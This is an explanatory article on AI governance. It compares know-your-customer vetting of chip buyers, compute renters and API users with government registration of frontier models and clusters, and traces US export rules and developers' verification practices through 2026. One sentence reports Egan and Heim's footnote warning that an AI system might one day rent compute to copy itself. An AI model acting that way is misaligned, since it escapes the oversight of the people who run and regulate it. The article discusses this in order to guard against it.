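# Know-your-customer checks on AI compute and API access compared with registration of AI models and clusters

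## What each instrument checks and records

Know-your-customer checks and registration are two ways for a government to find out who is building and using powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Under a know-your-customer rule (KYC, or vetting), a company that sells AI chips, rents out computing power or gives users access to a model must establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Under a registration rule, whoever owns a large computing cluster or develops a powerful model must file specified facts about it with a public authority. Both rules cost money to run and apply to much the same small group of companies, which raises the question of whether a government that knows who the customers are still needs a record of the models and clusters.

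Part of the answer lies in where each instrument sits between the sale of a chip and the use of a finished model.

### From chip to user

Developing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, requires a cluster of specialised AI chips linked by fast networks so that they can all work on one task. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that hold tens of thousands of these chips. Few developers can pay for such a data centre, so many of them rent access from companies that own one.

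The company that rents out the chips is a compute provider ("compute" means computing power), and the legal term for what it sells is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used the term in a 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* summarises IaaS as processing, storage, networks and similar basic resources on which customers can run software they choose.

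Other developers own their clusters, as Meta does, or work in close partnership with one large provider. A duty to vet cloud customers will miss a developer that trains on its own machines, unless the law also treats its in-house computing division as a provider, as Heim and colleagues want.

The developer trains the model on the cluster. Over weeks or months, software runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it can do. The finished model may stay inside the company for staff to use. The developer may also offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send requests to the model while it stays on servers the developer controls. Or the developer may publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model without an account that could be closed. Meta published the weights of Llama 3, but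 not its training data or code, according to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024).

### Units of compute

Rules on compute use three units, and two of them have confusingly similar names. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic steps in a whole task, such as a training run. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of those steps that a chip or cluster can do in a second. US export controls use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which also takes account of the length in bits of the numbers that the chip handles:

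TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate step computes A × B + C. The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, which a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) also follows. Because the score includes bit length, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

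National Law Review (2026) puts Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at 15,832 TPP. Dividing by 16 bits gives about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second (FLOP/s). At that speed, one H100 would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 of them would need about 117 days. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom run at full speed.

Cloud companies can calculate the total operations any customer has used. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that providers bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert directly into total operations. A limit in FLOP applies to a project, even if the project is spread over several sites, while a limit in FLOP/s or TPP applies to hardware, regardless of how it is used.

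### What KYC means in banking

AI policy borrowed KYC from anti-money-laundering rules. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act is the basis for these checks, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces it. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core requirements. A bank must identify its customers and verify their identity, do the same for the beneficial owners of any company that opens an account, understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor the account so that it can report suspicious transactions. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define a beneficial owner as anyone who holds 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one person who runs it. Indirect stakes are added together, so someone with 20% through one holding company and 16⅔% through another holds 36⅔% and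 counts as a beneficial owner. The bank records each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and identity number. It gets these details from whoever opens the account and may rely on them unless it has reason to doubt them. Shell companies have caused FinCEN trouble despite these checks. Since February 2026, a bank may check ownership once, when a company opens its first account, and repeat the check only if new facts or its own risk procedures call for it. The bank keeps the file and sends reports of suspicious activity to the government.

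### Five instruments

AI policy has borrowed this scheme for three kinds of customer. Registration adds two kinds of record.

| Instrument | Who collects, and from whom | When | What the record contains | Does the government see it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of chip buyers | The seller, from the buyer | Before the sale | Who the buyer is and, under current US rules, whom the buyer itself serves | No, though it can ask the seller for the file |
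| Vetting of compute renters | The compute provider, from the customer | Before large-scale use, then throughout | Identity, owners, stated purpose, amount of compute | In part: high-risk customers or large training runs |
| Vetting of API users | The developer, from the account holder | When the account opens, or before access to a restricted model | Identity and intended use | No |
| Registration of clusters | A public authority, from the owner | On acquisition or in advance, then at intervals | Existence, location, total computing power | Yes |
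| Registration of models | A public authority, from the developer | Around training, or before release | Training compute, security measures, test results | Yes |

**Chip buyers.** Companies in China that could not lawfully buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in third countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this "remote access" as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without taking delivery of the chips. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) makes exporters consider their buyers' customers too. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (the power of 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

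To show that it had no such knowledge, the exporter must obtain and keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether anyone in those countries owns or controls the customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not supply this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The exporter therefore keeps records on people it has never dealt with, and gives BIS those records on request. A few reports go to the government routinely. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions monthly reports from recipients headquartered in the US that take chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence. The rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because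 they are not exported.

**Compute renters.** Egan and Heim list what a provider might ask for, including proof of incorporation, a tax number, the names of directors and board members, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. The provider would check these against government registries, find out whether the customer sublets the compute, and keep monitoring how much the customer uses. The checks would start before a customer's cumulative use reached a set number of operations. Egan and Heim propose initially setting this threshold at about the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

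Purpose is the least reliable entry on the list, because a customer can misstate its plans and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data. The provider can still see how many chips the customer uses, how they are networked and how many hours they run. These tend to differ between training a model and running one, so they may reveal a false statement, though Egan and Heim say more research is needed on verification that respects privacy.

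Under their scheme, the government would hear only about customers that fit a high-risk profile, such as companies on a sanctions list, companies with funding of unclear origin, and companies that request far more compute than the leading models normally take. BIS's proposal of January 2024 would instead have required identity checks on foreign customers only, and a report to the Commerce Department on any foreign transaction that could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). Those reports would not have covered an American start-up training the same model. Providers would also have certified their checking procedures every year, as Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* notes.

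**API users.** An API customer's supplier is the model's developer or a company that resells access to the model. The customer rents no chips and never holds the model. Heim and colleagues therefore exclude services that offer a ready-made model from their definition of a compute provider, so a KYC duty on compute providers as they define them would not cover people who use a chatbot or build products on one. Where no law specifies what to ask customers, the developer decides. It may ask only for an email address and a payment card for ordinary use, but require proof of an employer and a research purpose for a model with dangerous abilities. The developer can also check the stated purpose against actual use much more easily than a cloud company can, because the requests arrive on servers it controls.

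**Clusters.** The fullest American text on registration is the rule that BIS proposed in September 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, listed it that November as not finalised. The rule covered any US person or company that acquired, developed or came to possess a cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s. The owner would email BIS a notice every quarter, including anything it planned for the next six months, but would not have to report who rents the machines. BIS would then send questions, with 30 days to answer. The executive order behind the proposal specified the core of the record, which was the cluster's existence, location and computing power. BIS would have kept the answers confidential,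 and it expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for clusters or models.

**Models.** The same proposal would have required notice of any training run above 10^26 operations. BIS would have asked about the protection of the training process, who owns the weights and who holds them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. McKernon and colleagues propose a national registry with fuller entries, covering the model's size, the amount and origin of its training data, an outline of its architecture, the developer's safety tests, and how the developer monitors for misuse after release. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. Most of the information would be confidential, but businesses could check a public list to confirm that the models they use are registered.

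These two designs differ most in timing. McKernon and colleagues would have developers file before they give the public access, because earlier entries would be less reliable and would burden companies with paperwork on experiments they never release. The drawback is that a developer could train a very capable model, use it only in-house and file nothing. The BIS proposal would have required that developer to give notice of the training run, often before it began.

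The model registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would not also serve as a register of clusters. They deliberately leave out the location of data centres because they fear a leak would help saboteurs and spies, but they ask for the total speed of the clusters involved and the name of any cloud provider. An official could then check the developer's figures against the provider's bills.

### Licensing and usage monitoring

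Writers on AI policy often discuss vetting and registration together with licensing and usage monitoring, and the four are easy to confuse. Suppose a start-up wants to rent 20,000 chips to train a model. Under vetting, the cloud company first asks for the owners' passports. Under registration, the start-up has to tell a government agency how large the training run will be, but may begin without a reply. Under licensing, it has to wait for the agency's approval. Under usage monitoring, the start-up later scans its users' requests for attempts to write malware.

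In practice, the four combine. The November 2026 chip rule is a licensing rule that depends on vetting, since the seller uses customer checks to learn whether it must apply for a licence. A January 2026 US export rule in the Federal Register instead makes vetting a condition of the licence to ship certain chips to China, by requiring the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC on those who use the chips remotely. McKernon and colleagues, however, keep licensing out of their registry. They consider AI safety standards still too immature for a government to grant or refuse permission based on them, although a registry could support a licensing system later.

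Monitoring can work without the other instruments. McKernon and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic already run automated classifiers to catch misuse of their models. A classifier can flag a request whether or not the company knows who sent it, but the company still needs a customer check to find out whether the sender is a student or a sanctioned laboratory.

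## The case for vetting customers of computing power

In October 2023, when Egan and Heim published their scheme, US export controls had kept the best American AI chips from Chinese buyers for a year, but no US rule clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. A bill introduced in Congress that July would have banned such rentals. Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, opposed the ban. They expected it to reduce American cloud companies' market share while China built up its own chip industry or rented elsewhere. They proposed that providers check the identity of their largest customers, so that the government could shut out a few of them and leave the rest alone.

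The scheme also had a domestic purpose. American cloud companies did not have to verify who their customers were before giving them access to advanced chips, and officials worried about the next generation of models had no routine way to learn who was training one.

### Why check at the point of rental

Egan and Heim start from the observation that more training compute generally produces a more capable model. If that holds, the largest training runs produce the models that most need watching, and whoever supplies the chips is well placed to notice those runs.

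A run of that size is hard to start quietly. It takes thousands of chips in one cluster, and chips were scarce in 2023, so a developer had to request them in advance. Such an order costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. Vetting would add some questions to that negotiation.

Few companies can provide the most advanced computing power. Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples. They cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run, and that American technology companies owned most of them. Only a minority of these data centres held AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. Egan and Heim consider this uncertainty another reason to vet customers, since vetting would help reduce it.

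A provider can easily work out how much computing power a customer uses from the bill, without opening the customer's files. This matters to cloud companies that promise customers privacy and to AI developers who guard their code and data.

Renting also leaves the supplier with some control after the deal. A cloud provider can cap, suspend or close an account at any time, and the US government can adjust the limit as circumstances change. Once a chip has gone abroad, however, the government cannot take it back or decide what it computes. A few chips may be harmless, but buyers can combine many small shipments into a cluster that the government cannot see or switch off, so export controls have to stop small sales as well as large ones.

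A customer that has finished training can copy the weights to another machine and keep the model even if the provider closes its account. The threat of a cut-off is most effective before and during the training run, so the checks have to come early.

Vetting could also help enforce other rules. If Congress made developers of the largest models meet cybersecurity standards, for example, the provider could ask them to confirm that they complied before it switched on the chips. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that an AI system might one day try to rent compute to copy itself, so providers should make sure each customer is a real legal entity. They leave developers' own clusters to further research.

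### The scheme step by step

The government first sets a threshold for how large a customer must be before the scheme applies. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the training compute of GPT-4, a level only a handful of models would have reached. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a company with that budget could afford the paperwork. But the compute used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would catch more customers each year. Government and industry would therefore review it regularly. They might lower it if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, or raise it if society became better prepared for AI's risks.

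The provider counts everything the customer runs, including experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that the total can be two to four times the compute used in the final training run. A customer might therefore cross the threshold with a final run that used only a quarter to half of the threshold amount. This errs on the side of caution, and the only consequence for the customer is a check.

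Most large customers would go through the checks when they sign the contract. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it from the start. If a customer's needs were unclear, the provider would keep a running count of its chip-hours and set warnings, for instance at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

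The larger the cluster, the less time the warnings allow. At full speed, a customer with 10,000 H100s would reach a threshold of 10^26 operations in about 117 days. The 50% warning would come around day 58 and the 80% warning around day 94, leaving more than three weeks for questions. With 100,000 H100s, the customer would go from 80% to 100% in a little over two days. A provider could hardly trace the owners of a foreign holding company in that time, although it would surely notice an order for 100,000 chips while negotiating the contract.

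The identity file resembles the one a bank keeps, and Egan and Heim think customers will have most of the information ready because their own banks have asked for it. They still expect some customers to hide behind shell companies, and suggest that government investigators make spot checks.

The provider checks the customer's actual use against its stated purpose throughout the contract. If a company rented chips to run a finished model and its usage started to look like training, the provider would reassess the customer. It would do the same if the customer bought far more compute than its stated project needed. Egan and Heim hoped for a technique they call "proof of training", which would let a customer confirm what it had used the chips for without showing the provider its data, but in 2023 this was only a concept.

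Next, the provider compares the customer with the government's high-risk profiles. Besides sanctions lists and unexplained money, these could include strong links to a "country of concern", such as an owner based there, a board with significant ties to it, a senior manager affiliated with a research institution there, or large data flows to or from it. Some legitimate companies will match, such as a start-up whose research director also holds a post at a university in Beijing. Because a match leads to a report and not to automatic refusal, a broad profile does limited harm to such a company, but officials would have to sort the worrying reports from the rest.

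Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme and be able to order providers to pause or end service to customers that broke the rules. They also proposed requiring providers to get a licence before supplying above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that exporters may not freely supply. Providers would keep records of the customers they served and those they turned away.

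Cloud providers would also share information with each other, so that a customer could not stay under the threshold by splitting a project among several of them. Antitrust law may restrict competitors from comparing customers like this. Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on this and suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

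Egan and Heim favour serious penalties, based on the history of banking regulation. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Egan and Heim also suggest rewards for employees who report violations.

Banking also shows how expensive vetting can become. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for compute because few customers and providers would be involved. That forecast holds only if the government keeps raising the threshold for checks as ordinary projects use more compute.

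### What the scheme leaves to other measures

Egan and Heim call their scheme a complement to other proposals and say it will not address every risk from AI. Some specialised models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons need little compute. A threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm providers and officials with reports about harmless customers, so Egan and Heim would leave such models to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on suspicious groups.

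They also leave aside inference, the running of a finished model. A customer can download an open-weight model and rent thousands of chips to run it without training anything, and the scheme includes no measure designed for that customer. They write that overseeing inference compute might later become a separate policy tool. In practice, training and inference are hard to separate, because both take a great deal of computing and providers meter chip-hours the same way for each.

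### How US law took up the idea

The US government has since drafted three measures to make companies vet the users of computing power, all of which concern foreign users. Egan and Heim also argued that providers should vet American companies that train frontier models, but none of the measures requires this.

| Measure | Who vets whom | What triggers it | What reaches the government | Status in December 2026 |
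|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme, October 2023 | Compute providers vet their largest customers | Total operations, at first about the level of GPT-4's training | Reports on high-risk customers | Academic proposal |
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers vet foreign customers | A foreign account, with a further duty for large-model training | Reports on such training and yearly certifications | Apparently never finalised |
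| Chip rule, January 2026 | Chinese chip buyers vet remote users | An application to ship H200-class chips to China or Macau | The buyer's vetting procedures and a list of certain remote users | In force |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Foreign data centres vet customers, and chip sellers collect the results | More than 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | Licence applications, and vetting records on request | In force, open for comment |

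### The 2024 cloud proposal

The scheme already had a possible legal basis. In 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers verify the identity of people who open accounts, as a defence against malicious cyber activity. Egan and Heim suggested building on that order, with a light check for all IaaS customers and a thorough one for those training frontier models.

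BIS's proposal of January 2024 also had two levels. The basic level, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes it, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. Resellers matter because a customer can rent American compute from a local company that bought it wholesale, and the American provider may know only that company. The second level was the report on large-model training.

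The two designs would have led to reports on different customers to the US government. Egan and Heim's providers would report a large customer with opaque funding even if its project looked ordinary. BIS would have received a report on a respected French laboratory whose finances raised no concerns if its model was powerful enough.

BIS accepted comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 but did not finish it before the Biden administration ended. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was the basis for the training reports, but his own 2021 order on identity checks remained in force. BIS does not seem to have issued a final rule since. The measures that took effect in 2026 rely on export controls, which give BIS authority over the chips.

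### Chinese buyers as vetters

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell certain chips to China, on conditions that include vetting. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP (total processing performance) and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, a class that includes Nvidia's H200.

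The exporter must send BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures, which must prevent remote use by military and intelligence bodies, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List. The exporter must also list the intended remote users who rent the chips as a service and are located, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify two promises: that the buyer will not pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees, and that it will not give banned users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

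Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, these promises still apply to the model after the training run, so at least on paper they cover the customer who finishes training and leaves with the weights. BIS also receives the names of intended users at the outset, but the list can go out of date as soon as the buyer finds new customers.

In another respect, the rule conflicts with the 2023 argument by Egan and Heim, who trusted vetting because the company doing it could switch off the chips and was subject to US law. Under the rule, the chips are in China and the vetting company is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to confirm the exporter's certifications routinely, by any methods it considers appropriate. It cannot close an account in a Chinese data centre, but it can refuse the next licence. That threat should matter to a buyer who expects to need more chips, but much less to one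 who has enough or can buy Chinese ones.

The easier policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, but those companies could often rent computing power there instead.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to new data centres that supplied computing power to Chinese customers. WilmerHale points out that BIS had once advised that export rules did not apply to a company that only provides computing capacity, since it ships nothing to the user. Whether the new rule can lawfully go beyond that advice is disputed.

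The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

#### The trigger

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the full text of the rule and, following an executive order, uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The limit of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power a data centre provides, or will provide, to companies from the listed countries, which include China, Macau, Russia and Iran. A company also counts as being from a listed country if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a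 Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Twelve million TPP is a modest amount of computing power in 2026. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or four racks of its GB300 system, exceed it. At 16 bits it corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, a speed at which 10^26 operations would take more than four years at full capacity. The rule therefore covers many customers who have far less computing power than they would need to train a frontier model.

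BIS also uses a different unit from the 2023 scheme. Egan and Heim would add up a customer's operations over time, whereas BIS looks at how much capacity the customer can use. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s for years without reaching the limit, while another that rented 800 for a month would exceed it. Measuring capacity has the advantage that nobody needs to find out whether the chips are training a model or running one. BIS wanted to cover both, so vetting can now include inference, which Egan and Heim set aside.

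An operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough. BIS may still change its counting method, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on it.

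Holland & Knight read the rule as also covering intermediaries, such as a company from an unlisted country that rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies a model to one. To apply the rule, a data centre has to ask whom its customers work for as well as who owns them.

#### What the seller must find out

The rule depends on what the seller knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The duty to collect the data centre's checks on its own customers stops a seller from protecting itself by never asking questions.

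Suppose the operator of a data centre in Japan rents 600 H200s, totalling about 9.5 million TPP at 15,832 each, to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. The operator orders more chips and plans to give this customer another 200, for a total of about 12.7 million TPP. The American seller asks for the operator's customer checks, sees the Chinese parent and the planned expansion, and has to apply for a licence. If the operator refuses to answer, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knew. BIS's wording of the trigger appears to cover everything destined for that data centre, so the seller might need a licence even for chips that the operator intends to rent to a Japanese bank.

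The checks must cover direct and indirect control as well as ownership. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rules through restructurings and spin-offs, according to National Law Review. Putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rules either, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content whenever someone in the chain knows of a prohibited use.

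The presumption gives honest sellers a strong reason to ask and data centres a strong reason to answer, since an operator that does not answer may be unable to buy chips. It is less effective against false answers, because the seller sees the data centre's paperwork but cannot directly see its customers, let alone whom they train models for.

#### After delivery

BIS has extended the duty past the sale to cover changes in an operator's customers. National Law Review explains that if the Japanese operator had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips but later takes one on above the limit, the operator itself must obtain a licence. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original purchase. Sellers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about the obligation. Katten advises data centres to keep a count for each customer group across linked sites, and to use contracts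 that forbid resale to companies from listed countries and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Egan and Heim valued American operators' power to cut off a customer, and such contracts would give foreign operators the same power.

The two had also written that the United States could enforce vetting abroad by threatening to withhold chips, but they wanted diplomacy first and, in the long run, an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. BIS has instead started with the threat, warning countries that tolerate evasion that they may face import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips.

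The rule is still narrower than the blanket ban that Egan and Heim opposed. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. To use the exemption, a supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made, according to Katten.

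Data centres that already served companies from listed countries above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Without one, they must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". The text is unclear about recommender systems during this period. Katten note that BIS's introduction to the rule gives operators of these systems 90 days and then requires a licence, although the rule itself exempts them. They advise companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it.

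## The case for vetting users of model APIs

Chip sellers and cloud companies can vet people who train models or run them on rented hardware. But most people who use a frontier model do so through an account with its developer, and never deal with the cloud company behind the service. Someone planning a fraud or a break-in can open an account in the same way.

The case for vetting API users is that the developer controls their access to the model. Outsiders can misuse a model that stays on the developer's servers only by sending it requests, and every request passes through the developer's systems. The developer can ask account holders who they are, examine what they send and close their accounts. Closing an account is more effective against an API user than against a cloud customer, who may have model weights to take elsewhere. API users do keep the model's outputs, which may include working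 attack code or enough answers to train another model (a practice called distillation), so the developer still has to notice misuse early.

The developer needs to know who the user is because the text of a request often does not show whether it is harmful. A hospital's security team may ask a model for an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system, to prove that the flaw is serious. A criminal may ask for the same program. A classifier that checks only the text will treat the two requests alike. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says that making safeguards both strong and precise enough for cybersecurity is a major challenge. A developer that knows which request comes from the hospital can answer that one and refuse the other.

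Identity checks also need support from monitoring. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it using credentials stolen from business customers. The real owner of a stolen account may have passed every check, so the developer can catch the thief only by noticing unusual activity. Anthropic had an interest in stressing the danger because it was defending a data policy that its customers disliked, but the reasoning applies to any developer.

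### Small bills and readable traffic

Egan and Heim could keep their scheme for cloud companies small because few customers spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. Far more customers use APIs, and they can do a lot with very little money. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the price of the company's most capable model for cybersecurity as $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it produces. A user who sends 50 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels, and gets 5 million back pays $600.

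A spending threshold would do little to identify dangerous customers. Heavy compute use can be a sign of dangerous training, but a developer offering an API mainly looks for misuse of a finished model, and writing an exploit may take less text than legitimate work such as a student's dissertation. Developers instead check customers who request a sensitive capability or whose accounts look suspicious.

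In return, the developer can read what its customers send, which cloud companies often promise not to do. Business customers have begun to limit this advantage. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its most powerful models for 30 days, to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. Customers objected, and in late November the company began to offer an alternative, which Metz describes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The customer stores the data on its own cloud service and holds the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the data from time to time for signs of an attack. If the software finds any, it sends the details to the customer and an alert to Anthropic, which cannot open the data.

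This should work well when a thief has taken over an honest company's account, because the company will want to investigate. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic then depends on the suspect to explain the alert. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a system that goes further and would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model processes them. A developer that cannot see the traffic is in much the same position as a cloud company, and has to rely more on what it learned about the customer at the start.

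### Company identity checks

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API in April 2025. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check was simpler than what Microsoft offered its business customers, and that it verified the organisation and not each person using the account. A company could pass without knowing which employee sent a particular request.

*API Organization Verification* describes OpenAI's current business and identity checks. OpenAI may require either or both before giving access to certain models or features. The business check asks for a company's legal name, address and activities or intended use, and sometimes a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the company for risk. The identity check requires a person to present an original government ID and, on request, a selfie. Each person may verify only one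 account or organisation, so a fraudster cannot use one willing helper's passport to verify dozens of accounts. The list of required information does not include the company's beneficial owners, whom an American bank would have to identify. Anyone who fails verification keeps their existing access.

Anthropic was more concerned with ownership when it tightened its terms in September 2025. Its services were already closed to customers in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies were using them through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies in those regions, including any they own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. For example, a Singapore company 60% owned by a group headquartered in Shanghai is barred from using Claude, even if all its staff and customers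 are in Singapore.

The company argues that authorities in such countries can compel businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. It also fears that these businesses will use Claude's answers to improve rival models. Checking individual requests would miss the first danger, because a subsidiary could send only harmless requests and later give the resulting software to an army.

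A bar of this kind requires the developer to find out who owns its customers. In the business check described in *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, but not a list of shareholders. Anthropic could use the number to look a company up in a public register, but this will not help if the register omits owners or lists only another holding company.

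Anthropic introduced the identity part of this check in April 2026 for what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A user may have to show a physical ID and take a live selfie when they try to use certain capabilities, or when Anthropic runs a routine check on the platform. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal, but does not keep copies.

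By checking selectively, Anthropic avoids collecting the passports of all its users, which would raise much stronger privacy objections. But it has to decide whom to check before it knows who they are.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and had already found thousands that nobody knew about. Anthropic gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The organisations paid $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received once they had used up credits from a fund of up to $100 million.

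A company like Apple is easy to identify, so Anthropic's task was to decide which organisations would do the most good with the model. According to Anthropic, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. It then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet security standards before it received access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

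Selecting partners by hand gave Anthropic close control, but it could not serve everyone with a good reason to use the model. The company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools. It also expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If so, restricting access would give defenders a head start of a year at most.

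General release required safeguards that would stop an anonymous user from misusing the model. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it described as safe for general use. These statements are easier to reconcile if the new safeguards were strong but imprecise, and so blocked much legitimate work along with the attacks, and the models that followed support this explanation.

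### One model with two levels of access

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

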